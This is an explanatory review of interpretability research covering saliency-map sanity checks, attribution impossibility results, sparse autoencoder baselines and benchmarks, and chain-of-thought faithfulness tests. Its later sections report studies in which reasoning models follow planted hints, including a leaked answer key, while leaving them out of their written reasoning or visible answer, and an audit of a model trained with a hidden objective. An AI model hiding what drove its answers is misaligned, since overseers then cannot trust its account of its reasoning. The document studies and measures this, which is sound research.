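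The results of these tests can depend more on the network than on the saliency method. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) ran the tests on three networks that locate objects in photographs, using 15 images and scoring the changes mostly by eye. All four methods they tried got the top score of 7 on one network, EfficientDet-D0, and 5 on another. On the third, Faster R-CNN, guided backpropagation scored 1. It scored higher on EfficientDet-D0 because that network has no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation has nothing to modify and works like the plain gradient.

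How much a map changes also depends on the kind of data. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) randomized an image network and found that integrated gradients maps kept much of the image's structure. Without the multiplication by the input, the SSIM was about half as high. On BERT, a language model they had trained to judge whether film reviews were positive, the maps became dissimilar with or without the multiplication. A language model represents each word by a long list of numbers, and researchers add up the contributions of those numbers to get one value per word, so positive and negative contributions largely cancel. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend making every map both with and without the multiplication, which would show a user how much of the map comes from the image alone.

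### Noise and the order of randomization

Binder, Weber and colleagues gave a more technical reply in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022). They compared the randomization test with an occlusion test, which covers the regions a map marks as most important and measures how far the network's confidence falls. On 1,000 ImageNet images, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation did much better than the plain gradient and integrated gradients, though it had done worse than both in the randomization test. Several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that passes the output score back through the network in shares, also did much better than those two in the occlusion test.

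Part of the explanation lies in the similarity measure. For two patches A and B with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ_AB, the index is

SSIM = [(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

where C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If the maps are unrelated noise, σ_AB is about zero and the second factor nearly vanishes. With both variances at 0.05 and C₂ at 0.0009, for example, it is about 0.009, compared with 1 for identical patches. A method that produced random noise would therefore appear highly sensitive to the weights. Plain gradients in deep ReLU networks do resemble noise, so some of the change that earned them a pass may say little about the model.

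The order of randomization also helps explain why the maps change so little. Randomizing from the top layer down leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers do not respond to a pixel, the layers above cannot respond to it either, so a faithful map should leave that pixel dark both before and after randomization. Large activity in the lower layers also tends to stay influential. Suppose one group of units is ten times as active as another group of equal size. Binder and colleagues proved that, with random weights, the less active group contributes more in total to the next unit no more than about 3% of the time. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activity past a layer unchanged. When the researchers randomized one layer of such a network, its scores for the 1,000 possible labels remained strongly correlated with the original scores, so a map that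 changed completely would have been wrong.

They conclude that the test can show whether randomization affects a method's maps at all, but should not be used to rank the methods that pass. Both of their arguments support this, but neither fully defends guided backpropagation, because its maps also stayed the same when all the weights were random, including those in the lower layers. The best defence against that result is still Yona and Greenfeld's, that the task may have made the same map correct for both networks.

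Success in the occlusion test does not prove faithfulness either. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that blurring patches creates unusual images, and a method could score well by marking the main object without using the network. Their comparison did not include an edge detector, which would have shown how well a method can score that way. Several of them had also developed LRP, one of the higher-scoring methods.

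### The revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the randomization test. Their first version randomizes the layers from the bottom up and averages the maps from 50 slightly noisy copies of the image, which removes much of the noise in the maps. Gradient-based methods then did worse, as expected from Binder and colleagues' argument. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so the noise that averaging removes explains only a small part of the difference.

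The second version does away with comparing two maps. It sorts the values in a map into bins and calculates their entropy, ξ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of values in bin i. Entropy is low when most values fall in a few bins and high when they are spread evenly. The score is the relative increase after someone randomizes the whole network:

(ξ(random) − ξ(trained)) / ξ(trained)

A faithful map should become more disordered, so the score should be positive. Hedström and colleagues tried ten methods on four combinations of network and dataset. No method was consistently the best, and none produced maps as disordered as pure noise, even when the network was fully random. They concluded that all ten perform poorly in absolute terms.

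That judgement may be too harsh. The one-layer example suggests that a random network still responds to edges, in which case a faithful map of it would also contain edges. The new score still has the old limitation, because the entropy depends only on the distribution of values, so swapping values between pixels would leave it unchanged. Both versions are available in Quantus, a public software library for evaluating explanations, so a developer can now run them on a particular network and task instead of relying on the 2018 results.

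### What an attribution reveals about behaviour

People usually consult a saliency map to learn how the model would behave if something were different. A hospital may ask whether its X-ray model reacts to a watermark, and a loan applicant may ask whether a higher income would help. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied what one can infer about such questions from feature attributions. A feature attribution assigns a number to each input, and a saliency map shows those numbers as an image.

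Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output for the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, a popular method for tabular data that averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

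These properties do not help the applicant, as a hypothetical example shows. A bank scores people on income alone, and the baseline is an income of zero.

| Income (thousands) | Score under model A | Score under model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 40 (the applicant) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 0.75 | 0.40 |

When a model has a single input, completeness means the attribution must equal the difference in output, which is 0.60 for both models. A raise would help the applicant under model A and hurt her under model B, but she cannot tell from the attribution which model the bank uses. By linearity, the same holds if the bank adds separate terms for age and debt.

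Bilodeau and colleagues treat the applicant's inference as a statistical test. She uses some rule to decide, from the attribution alone, whether to reject the hypothesis that more income raises the score. The rule's specificity is the probability that she keeps the hypothesis when it is true, and its sensitivity is the probability that she rejects it when it is false, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem is that

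specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip has a specificity and a sensitivity of 0.5, which already reaches this limit. No rule can guarantee a better result without some knowledge of the model or the data. A published study of eligibility rules for cancer trials concluded that rules with SHAP values near zero had no effect on the results, but near-zero SHAP values don't establish that.

The theorem allows the model to be any of a wide range of functions, including odd ones like model B. Neural networks can represent such functions, but training might rarely produce them, so experiments are needed to show how much the result matters in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and checked the inferences by changing one input at a time and running the network again. SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every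 case. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, though nobody could have known in advance which ones.

On the three image datasets, every method performed close to chance. This result is less damaging to saliency maps than it sounds, because the experiments tested single pixels, while people use the maps to look at whole regions. The theorem extends to groups of inputs, but it does not show how often regional maps mislead people about trained networks. The plain gradient is also provably reliable for very small changes to the input.

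They propose testing the model directly instead. A hospital worried about the watermark can alter its pixels many times and record whether the diagnosis changes, the same kind of intervention as the postcode swap. For a watermark of ten pixels and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, they calculate that roughly 20,000 runs would detect a small effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so the test is impractical for large regions unless the hospital can narrow down which changes matter, for example by removing the whole watermark at once.

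### Attributions when inputs are correlated

When inputs are correlated, even very simple models can produce the same scores but have different gradient maps. Suppose two pixels always have the same brightness. The models f = 2x₁ and f = 2x₂ are then equal on every image, but their gradient maps are (2, 0) and (0, 2). A developer who retrains the network might get either model. The pneumonia records posed a similar problem, since the number of diseases could serve as a proxy for asthma.

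*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, generalizes this with a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. In the example, a faithful ranking puts the first pixel on top for one model and the second on top for the other, so it is not stable under retraining. A ranking that stays the same is wrong about at least one of the models. Calling the pixels tied avoids both problems but leaves the ranking incomplete. The proof requires only that equally good models disagree about which input matters more.

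*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attributions cannot represent some very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and proposes scoring groups of inputs instead. A score of 2 for the pair of pixels would be right for both models. Someone who needs a ranking of single inputs can still check how reliable it is by retraining the model several times and seeing whether the order changes. *The Attribution Impossibility* offers practitioners and regulators a template for disclosing this instability.

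## Sparse autoencoders compared with random baselines

Even a faithful saliency map does not show what the network did with the marked pixels. Many researchers have tried to interpret language models' internal activity directly. These models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer represents every token as a list of numbers. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, each list has 2,304 numbers. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so examining neurons one at a time reveals little.

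According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. It gives each concept a direction, meaning a pattern across many neurons, and adds up the directions of the few concepts that apply to the current token. Someone who found the directions could list the active concepts. Researchers train a small network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find these directions.

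### How an SAE rewrites a layer's activity

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes a layer's activity **x** and computes how active each of m features is, giving numbers z₁ to z_m that are zero or positive. The decoder has a direction **d** for each feature and uses them to rebuild the activity:

**x̂** = z₁**d**₁ + … + z_m**d**_m + **b**

where **b** is a constant. In the standard version, training adjusts both halves to minimize the average of

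‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ(z₁ + … + z_m)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes feature activity, which pushes most features to zero, and λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the error.

Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations (3, 4), and the sparse autoencoder has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8).

| Reconstruction | Squared error | Total feature activity | Loss if λ = 0.1 |
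|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) | 0 | 7 | 0.7 |
| 5 × (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 4 × (0, 1) | 9 | 4 | 9.4 |

The first two reconstructions are both perfect, but training favours the one that uses a single feature. Newer designs limit the number of active features in other ways. TopK, for example, keeps only the k most active features for each token.

Researchers hoped that each feature would correspond to one concept. Early SAEs trained on small language models had features that seemed to respond to DNA sequences or legal terminology. Researchers later trained SAEs on much larger models, including Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, so researchers usually have a language model read the text that activates each one and write a short description, or label.

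### Three claims behind one doubt

Sceptics sometimes respond that "the labels are stories we tell." People can find a theme in almost any set of sentences, so the worry is reasonable, but nobody can test it in this form. It may mean any of three things:

- SAE features are no better than random ones. Clearly higher scores than a random baseline would refute this.
- SAEs miss the features that really make up a network's activity. Researchers can check this by building artificial activity from known features and seeing whether an SAE recovers them.
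- SAE features do not help with practical tasks. Beating simple alternatives at a useful task would refute this.

Researchers already had a way to test whether the descriptions are made up. They give a description to a second language model and ask it to predict which new texts will activate the feature. If half of the texts activate it, a made-up description should score about 50%. Descriptions of ordinary SAE features can score about 90%, so many of them predict when a feature is active. It is harder to tell whether such a feature reflects anything the original model learned.

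### SAEs trained on random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the idea behind the 2018 randomization tests for saliency maps. They took open language models from the Pythia family, ranging from 70 million to about 7 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on the original models and on four kinds of altered model:

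- one with random numbers in place of all its weights, with the same mean and variance as the originals
- one with random weights except for the trained vectors that represent tokens at the input and output
- the model as it was before training
- a control that used the trained weights but received a new random vector each time a token appeared, so a repeated word had no consistent representation

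The researchers sampled 100 features from each SAE. A Llama model described each feature, then used the description to judge whether the right tokens were highlighted in a text. On the largest model tested, scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider on the smaller models, and a 2023 experiment with one-layer models had distinguished the two well.

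The descriptions failed in the control, where the features had nothing consistent to respond to, so lenient scoring alone does not explain the high scores for random networks. Those scores probably reflect structure in the text. Any passage contains only a few of the words in a language, so its representation is sparse before the network does anything. If **x** = D**z**, where **z** is a list with few active entries, then multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives W**x** = (WD)**z**. The directions change but the same few entries are active, and an SAE can find them. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can make their inputs sparser, but they did not determine which effect matters more.

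A description such as "the word *serendipitous*" can therefore be correct for a random network as well as a trained one. Yona and Greenfeld made a similar point about saliency maps that highlight a handwritten digit for both kinds of network. Even when the description is correct, it is not evidence that the network has learned anything.

The trained and random models did differ on a second measure, how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The researchers calculated this with the same entropy formula that Hedström and colleagues applied to saliency maps. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of about 2.1. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if features there were more abstract, but stayed low in the random models. Entropy is not enough by itself,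 because the control's features had high entropy but no usable descriptions. Only the trained models had both accurate descriptions and entropy that rose in later layers.

An earlier version of the paper was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. In the current title, the researchers fault the metrics instead, which summarizes the evidence better. They explicitly do not claim that SAEs capture nothing extra from trained models.

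### Known features that SAEs failed to recover

Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations from features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each example by adding up about 20 of them in varying amounts. They trained four kinds of SAE on these examples, each with 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at once, to match how the data was made.

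They measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average. They measured recovery by the cosine similarity between each true direction and the closest direction in the SAE. Cosine similarity is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular.

In the more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7 to 9%, almost all of them common ones.

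The small example above shows how an SAE can reconstruct well with the wrong feature. If the true direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the SAE uses (0, 1), it rebuilds (3, 4) as (0, 4). The squared error is 9 out of 25, so the wrong feature still accounts for 64% of the activity.

The figure of 7 to 9% is less bad than it sounds, because some features were much more common than others. Under the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues chose, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activations, and the rarest half account for less than 1%. An SAE that learns the common features has therefore learned much of what the data contains. This is little help to someone looking for a rare but dangerous behaviour, because the SAE may miss its features.

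Poor recovery is harder to excuse in the simpler version of the experiment, where all the features were equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka still each explained about 67% of the variance, yet only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any BatchTopK feature. TopK recovered 99.9% of the true features, so the task was possible.

These results show that good reconstruction does not prove an SAE has found the true features, but they don't measure what share of a real model's features SAEs find. The artificial features were independent of one another, unlike concepts in language, and a real network's activity may not be a sum of separate features. TopK's success may not carry over either, since on a real language model its scores, like those of the other designs, were close to those of partly random SAEs.

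Retraining provides a partial check on real models. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that only about 30% of features reappeared when they trained the same SAE from different random starting points. At least some features therefore depend on the SAE's starting point as well as on the language model.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on the activity of real language models while limiting what the SAEs could learn. In one baseline, they froze the decoder's directions at random values. In another, they let each decoder direction change but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or higher. In a third, they froze the encoder's directions, which largely fixes the text that activates each feature.

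The comparison used four measures: explained variance, the accuracy of the descriptions, sparse probing and causal editing. Sparse probing tests how well the single best feature identifies a concept, such as a person's profession. In one example of causal editing, some of the feature values for "Paris" are replaced with those for "Tokyo". A successful edit changes the country the model gives for Paris to Japan but leaves the language Parisians speak as French.

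The paper's summary reports that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But the baseline scores come from different baselines, as the results for BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B show.

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
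| Decoder frozen at random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Encoder frozen at random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No single baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure. The frozen decoder came close on probing but did much worse on editing, and the nearly frozen decoder did the reverse. Across two language models and several versions of each baseline, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

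Training can also change the nearly frozen decoder more than its name suggests. A direction of length 1 can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still have a similarity of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to it, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In 2,304 dimensions, a random start is almost perpendicular to any particular true feature, so training can bring each direction to a similarity of about 0.6 with one. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a true feature lying close enough for an exact match is below 10⁻³⁰⁰, but a useful partial match is still possible.

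A feature's description score depends on when the feature is active, which the encoder determines. In the baselines with random decoders, the encoder was still trained. When the researchers froze the encoder, only about 30% of features had a description score above 0.7. So in the baseline that came closest to 0.90, training had shaped when the features were active.

Other results show that some of the measures are weak. The random encoder's probing score was well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and its margin over guessing was more than 60% of the trained SAE's. Among 73,728 random directions, some will fit a concept by chance. The editing score is partly based on leaving other facts unchanged, so an edit that does nothing gets about half the maximum score. On Llama-3-8B, one baseline had an explained variance of zero but scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained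 SAE.

If people who took a course average 72 on an exam and people who did not take it average 69, the exam is a poor test of whether the course works, but the course may still have taught something. Similarly, a measure that gives similar scores to trained and partly random SAEs is not a severe test, so passing it is weak evidence that the features are real. Showing that SAEs are useless would require a test that a useful SAE would probably pass and that real SAEs fail. Korznikov and colleagues likewise call their findings a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs.

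### How reliable the measures are

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined six measures from SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs. He first ran each measure five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, two single runs must differ by about 3.93s for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level. For three of the measures, the table lists this threshold alongside the gaps in Korznikov and colleagues' results.

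| Measure | Trained SAE minus closest baseline | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.03 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one feature | 0.029 | 0.035 |
| Causal editing | −0.008 | 0.004 |

By this standard, the gap in probing is too small to detect in a single run. The thresholds are also too low for comparing different SAEs, because they omit the variation from retraining an SAE. Korznikov and colleagues' editing scores had standard deviations of about 0.04 to 0.05 over three runs, so a difference of 0.008 could easily be chance. Some apparent ties between trained and random SAEs may therefore be real differences that the measures are too noisy to detect.

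Chanin then tested whether a higher score means a better SAE. Two measures, SCR and TPP, failed badly. Both involve deleting features and checking whether the deletion affects only the intended concept. In one standard version of each, scores fell during training, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. On artificial data, SCR also gave a perfect SAE, built from the known features, a lower score than 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

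Sparse probing did better, in that its rankings of SAEs on the artificial data agreed fairly well with how closely their features matched the true ones. But it couldn't tell the better SAEs apart. Nearly all of them scored above 99% in one version of the test, while their average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. These results are compatible with the random baselines' good probing scores, because a measure can rank trained SAEs in roughly the right order and still give a poor one a high score.

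The description and editing scores have not been checked this way, because both require natural language and the artificial data contain none. The most reliable measure was sae-probes, a newer form of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5. Its threshold for one feature is 0.004, compared with 0.035 for the older form. Korznikov and colleagues used five kinds of concept, so repeating their comparison on the 113 datasets would be a stricter test.

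### SAEs on practical tasks

Practical tasks avoid some of these problems, because people can check the result without knowing the true features. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested two such tasks in *AxBench*, using Gemma models and 500 concepts per experiment. One was to detect whether a text contained a concept. The other was to steer the model to include the concept in its answers while staying fluent and following the user's instructions. They steered with a direction **w** by adding a multiple of it to a layer's activity.

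Difference-in-means, a very simple alternative to SAEs, subtracts the model's average activity on texts without the concept from its average activity on texts with it. The researchers also tried prompting the model, counting the words in the text, and LoRA, a way to fine-tune a model with little compute. Detection scores are AUC, as for the pneumonia models, and steering scores run from 0 to 2.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
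|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE, feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The rise from 0.695 to 0.917 suggests that the descriptions caused much of the SAEs' problem. The SAE already contained the better feature, but the published description pointed to a different one. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions written by language models tend to focus on particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts. This supports the sceptics' complaint about labels more directly than the random baselines do. But the improved SAE score was about the same as the score for counting words, which requires no access to the model's activity, and choosing features with examples did not improve steering.

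Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underestimated SAEs. They used supervision both to select features and to describe them, and report steering results nearly as good as the LoRA reference. If that result holds up, SAEs contain directions much more useful for steering than AxBench's results suggested. But a user would need supervision to find them, and LoRA itself was well behind prompting in AxBench.

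In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well SAEs could detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those in the training data. SAEs did worse than linear probes, which are weighted sums of a layer's activity fitted to labelled examples. Because of this result and parallel work, the team made basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

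*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested SAEs in conditions that should favour them, such as scarce data and wrong labels. SAEs sometimes won on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of other methods did not consistently improve results. SAEs could expose spurious correlations and poor-quality data, but simple methods did about as well. In a separate post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers warned that lower reconstruction error may be a poor guide to performance on tasks people care about.

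There is a strong case against using current SAEs to detect a known concept. Several teams compared them with methods that need less compute, on tasks with clear answers, and the other methods usually performed better. A linear probe is a better starting point for a developer who wants to detect harmful requests and has labelled examples.

### Audits and targeted corrections

The best defence of SAEs is that these tasks leave out their main advantage. Training a probe requires examples of a concept someone has already thought of, whereas an SAE produces features without anyone specifying concepts in advance. SAEs might therefore help with the worry that led Caruana's group to reject their neural network, which was that it might contain harmful patterns nobody had thought of.

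A fair test of discovery would be to hide a fault in a model and see whether people can find it. Researchers at Anthropic published an exercise of this kind in 2025. Teams audited a language model that had been given a hidden objective, using SAEs among other tools. Semantic search, which finds text by its meaning, was also a good baseline, so the exercise is stronger evidence that SAEs can help with an audit than that auditors need them.

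Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used SAEs to study why a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples can start to misbehave more widely. They reported in 2025 that they could control this misbehaviour through features that seemed to represent personas. The description of such a feature can be tested, because if it is right, changing the feature's activity should change how the model behaves.

Samuel Marks and colleagues used SAE features to correct a classifier that identified people's professions from their biographies. Gender and profession were correlated in the training data, so the classifier could rely on gender. The researchers reduced the bias by deleting features that seemed to represent gender. Deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well, so this task did not require an SAE.

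A 2024 project by Karvonen and colleagues is more favourable to SAEs. It aimed to stop a model from using regular expressions, a notation for text patterns, in its code. Wu and colleagues, despite their own negative findings, report that SAEs gave the project the best available trade-off between controlling the model and preserving its abilities. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, also count the project as a success, but describe it as promoting regular expressions instead of preventing them.

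Lee and colleagues think most SAE features are not yet dependable enough for repairs. Changing a feature can affect several behaviours at once, and the effect can vary between similar inputs. In one case, researchers found a refusal feature in chat data that did not carry over to ordinary web text. Lee and colleagues argue that a testable claim about a repair needs a stable feature, a predicted effect and a clear criterion for failure. SAEs can sometimes provide these, as in the regular-expression project, but a developer cannot tell from a few successes how often to expect them.

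### Changes in research practice

Google DeepMind continued to work on SAEs after making them a lower priority, and later in 2025 it published Gemma Scope 2, a collection of interpretability tools for its open models. The larger change has been in how researchers evaluate new SAEs. Heap and colleagues recommend routine comparisons with random networks, along with measures of how abstract the features are. Chanin advises against using SCR and TPP at all, and SAEBench now includes the 113-dataset version of sparse probing.

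Korznikov and colleagues turned their baselines into a checklist for anyone who claims that a new SAE design finds meaningful features. The developer trains the three partly random SAEs on the same data, scores them on every measure used to support the claim, and repeats the training with several seeds where possible. The developer also reports the gap on each measure separately, which would prevent anyone from combining the best scores of different baselines to claim a tie. A design that clearly beats all three baselines would have better evidence behind it than most published SAEs.

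## Whether written reasoning shows why a model gave its answer

Anyone can read a chain of thought, the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer, whereas using a sparse autoencoder takes special tools. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought, and many researchers treat this text as the explanation that other black boxes lack. In *CoT Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) reviewed a year's papers that used chains of thought and estimated that 244 of 1,000 also regarded them as a way to make a model interpretable.

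Critics object that a model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer, because a language model can write a convincing argument for an answer it reached in some other way. Nobody can test the objection in this form, because nobody has a full list of what led to an answer. Researchers made it testable by adding one cause of the answer themselves and checking whether the written reasoning mentions it.

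### Adding a hint to a question

Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question. A researcher asks again, adding a note that a Stanford professor favours C, and this time the model answers C. Only the note has changed, so it probably caused the new answer. So far, this is the same test as the postcode swap in the loan example. The researcher then compares the effect of the change with the model's own account by checking whether its written reasoning mentions the professor.

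The mention rate is the percentage of questions where the reasoning mentions the hint, out of those where the model's answer moves to the hinted option. A rate near 100% would refute the objection for that kind of hint.

Some answers would have changed anyway, because a language model can answer the same question differently on a second attempt. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), from a research organisation that tests AI systems, reports that Anthropic corrected for this by assuming that a guess is equally likely to land on any option. On that assumption, moves to options that nobody hinted at show how common accidental moves are. If there are n options, and O answers moved to one of the n − 2 that were neither the original answer nor the hinted one, then about O / (n − 2) of the moves to the hinted option were accidental. The corrected rate is

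M / (H − O / (n − 2))

In this invented example, a researcher asks 1,000 questions with four options each.

| After the hint | Questions |
|---|---|
| Same answer as before | 600 |
| Moved to the hinted option (H) | 300 |
| Moved to one of the other two options (O) | 100 |
| Moved to the hinted option and mentioned the hint (M) | 100 |

The uncorrected rate is 100 / 300, or 33%. About 100 / 2 = 50 of the moves to the hinted option were accidental, so the corrected rate is 100 / 250, or 40%.

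The correction can be too small when the hint gives the right answer, because a model that tries again may rule out some wrong options and guess among the rest. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 198 hard science questions twice, with no hint either time. The model got 52 wrong on the first attempt and 16 of those right on the second. If the second attempt had included a correct hint, a researcher might have attributed all 16 changes to the hint.

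### Mention rates from 2023 to 2026

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), using difficult reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. In some prompts, they arranged the worked examples so that the position of the correct answer followed a pattern, and in others they suggested an answer. These features influenced the models' answers but did not appear in the written reasoning. The forum essay *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes this result as ruling out the simplest causal picture, in which the question affects the answer only through the written reasoning. This conclusion is narrower than "the reasoning is a story", because the reasoning could still be one of several influences on the answer.

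Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) added six kinds of hint to questions from MMLU (many academic subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science) to test whether two reasoning models would mention the hints that influenced their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). Responses that left out the hint tended to be longer, so lack of space does not seem to explain the omissions. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers raised the rate only modestly before the gains levelled off.

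Young then tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download, from nine developers. Each model answered 498 questions (300 from MMLU and 198 from GPQA) once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs across all models. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer. The five hints that added text moved the answer to the hinted option in 10,276 cases. The sixth only reordered the options, and Young left it out of the main comparison.

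Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning depended on the hint in 69.7% of cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was only weakly related to model size. Young also used a second method, which accepted any response containing a telltale phrase and had three other language models judge the rest.

| Hint | Cases | Mention rate, Sonnet judge | Mention rate, phrases then judges |
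|---|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data tags contain this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor hint has the second-lowest rate by one method and the highest by the other. A response can mention the professor and then argue for the answer on other grounds. A phrase search counts that as disclosure, but a judge who looks for dependence on the hint may not. Young (2026) compared three methods on the same responses in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* and got overall rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by one method and seventh by another.

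A published mention rate depends on the model, the hints and the judging rule. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, nearly twice the figure Anthropic had reported. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, his judge was more generous and the model was possibly newer. Both studies still found many cases where a hint changed the answer but the reasoning didn't acknowledge it.

Young's formula also leaves out the correction for accidental moves, which matters most for weak hints. The hint about a previous answer moved only 650 of 5,976 answers. Suppose 3% of answers, about 179, would have moved to the hinted option anyway. The true figure is probably no higher, since reordering the options moved about 3% in total. The correction would raise the rate for this hint from 36% to 49%, but the rate for the stolen answer key only from 79% to 84%. Accidental moves could therefore explain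 some of the gap between the two hints, but not most of it.

The rate at which a model acknowledges misleading hints may not carry over to helpful ones. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones.

### The reasoning and the visible answer

Users of a reasoning model may see only the final answer, which can leave out what the reasoning disclosed. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which the same 12 models had followed a misleading hint, and searched the reasoning and the answer separately for words connected with the hint.

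| Where hint-related words appeared | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

The models differed greatly. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used such words in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its 819 answers, whereas Qwen3.5-27B used them in its reasoning but not in its answer in only about 20% of cases.

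Many of these omissions are less worrying than the totals make them seem. For the models with the widest gaps, the visible answer in most cases was just a letter, with no explanation that could be false. The search was also more likely to find matches in the reasoning, because the reasoning is much longer and the word lists included "evaluation", "source" and "consistent", which can appear for reasons unconnected with the hint.

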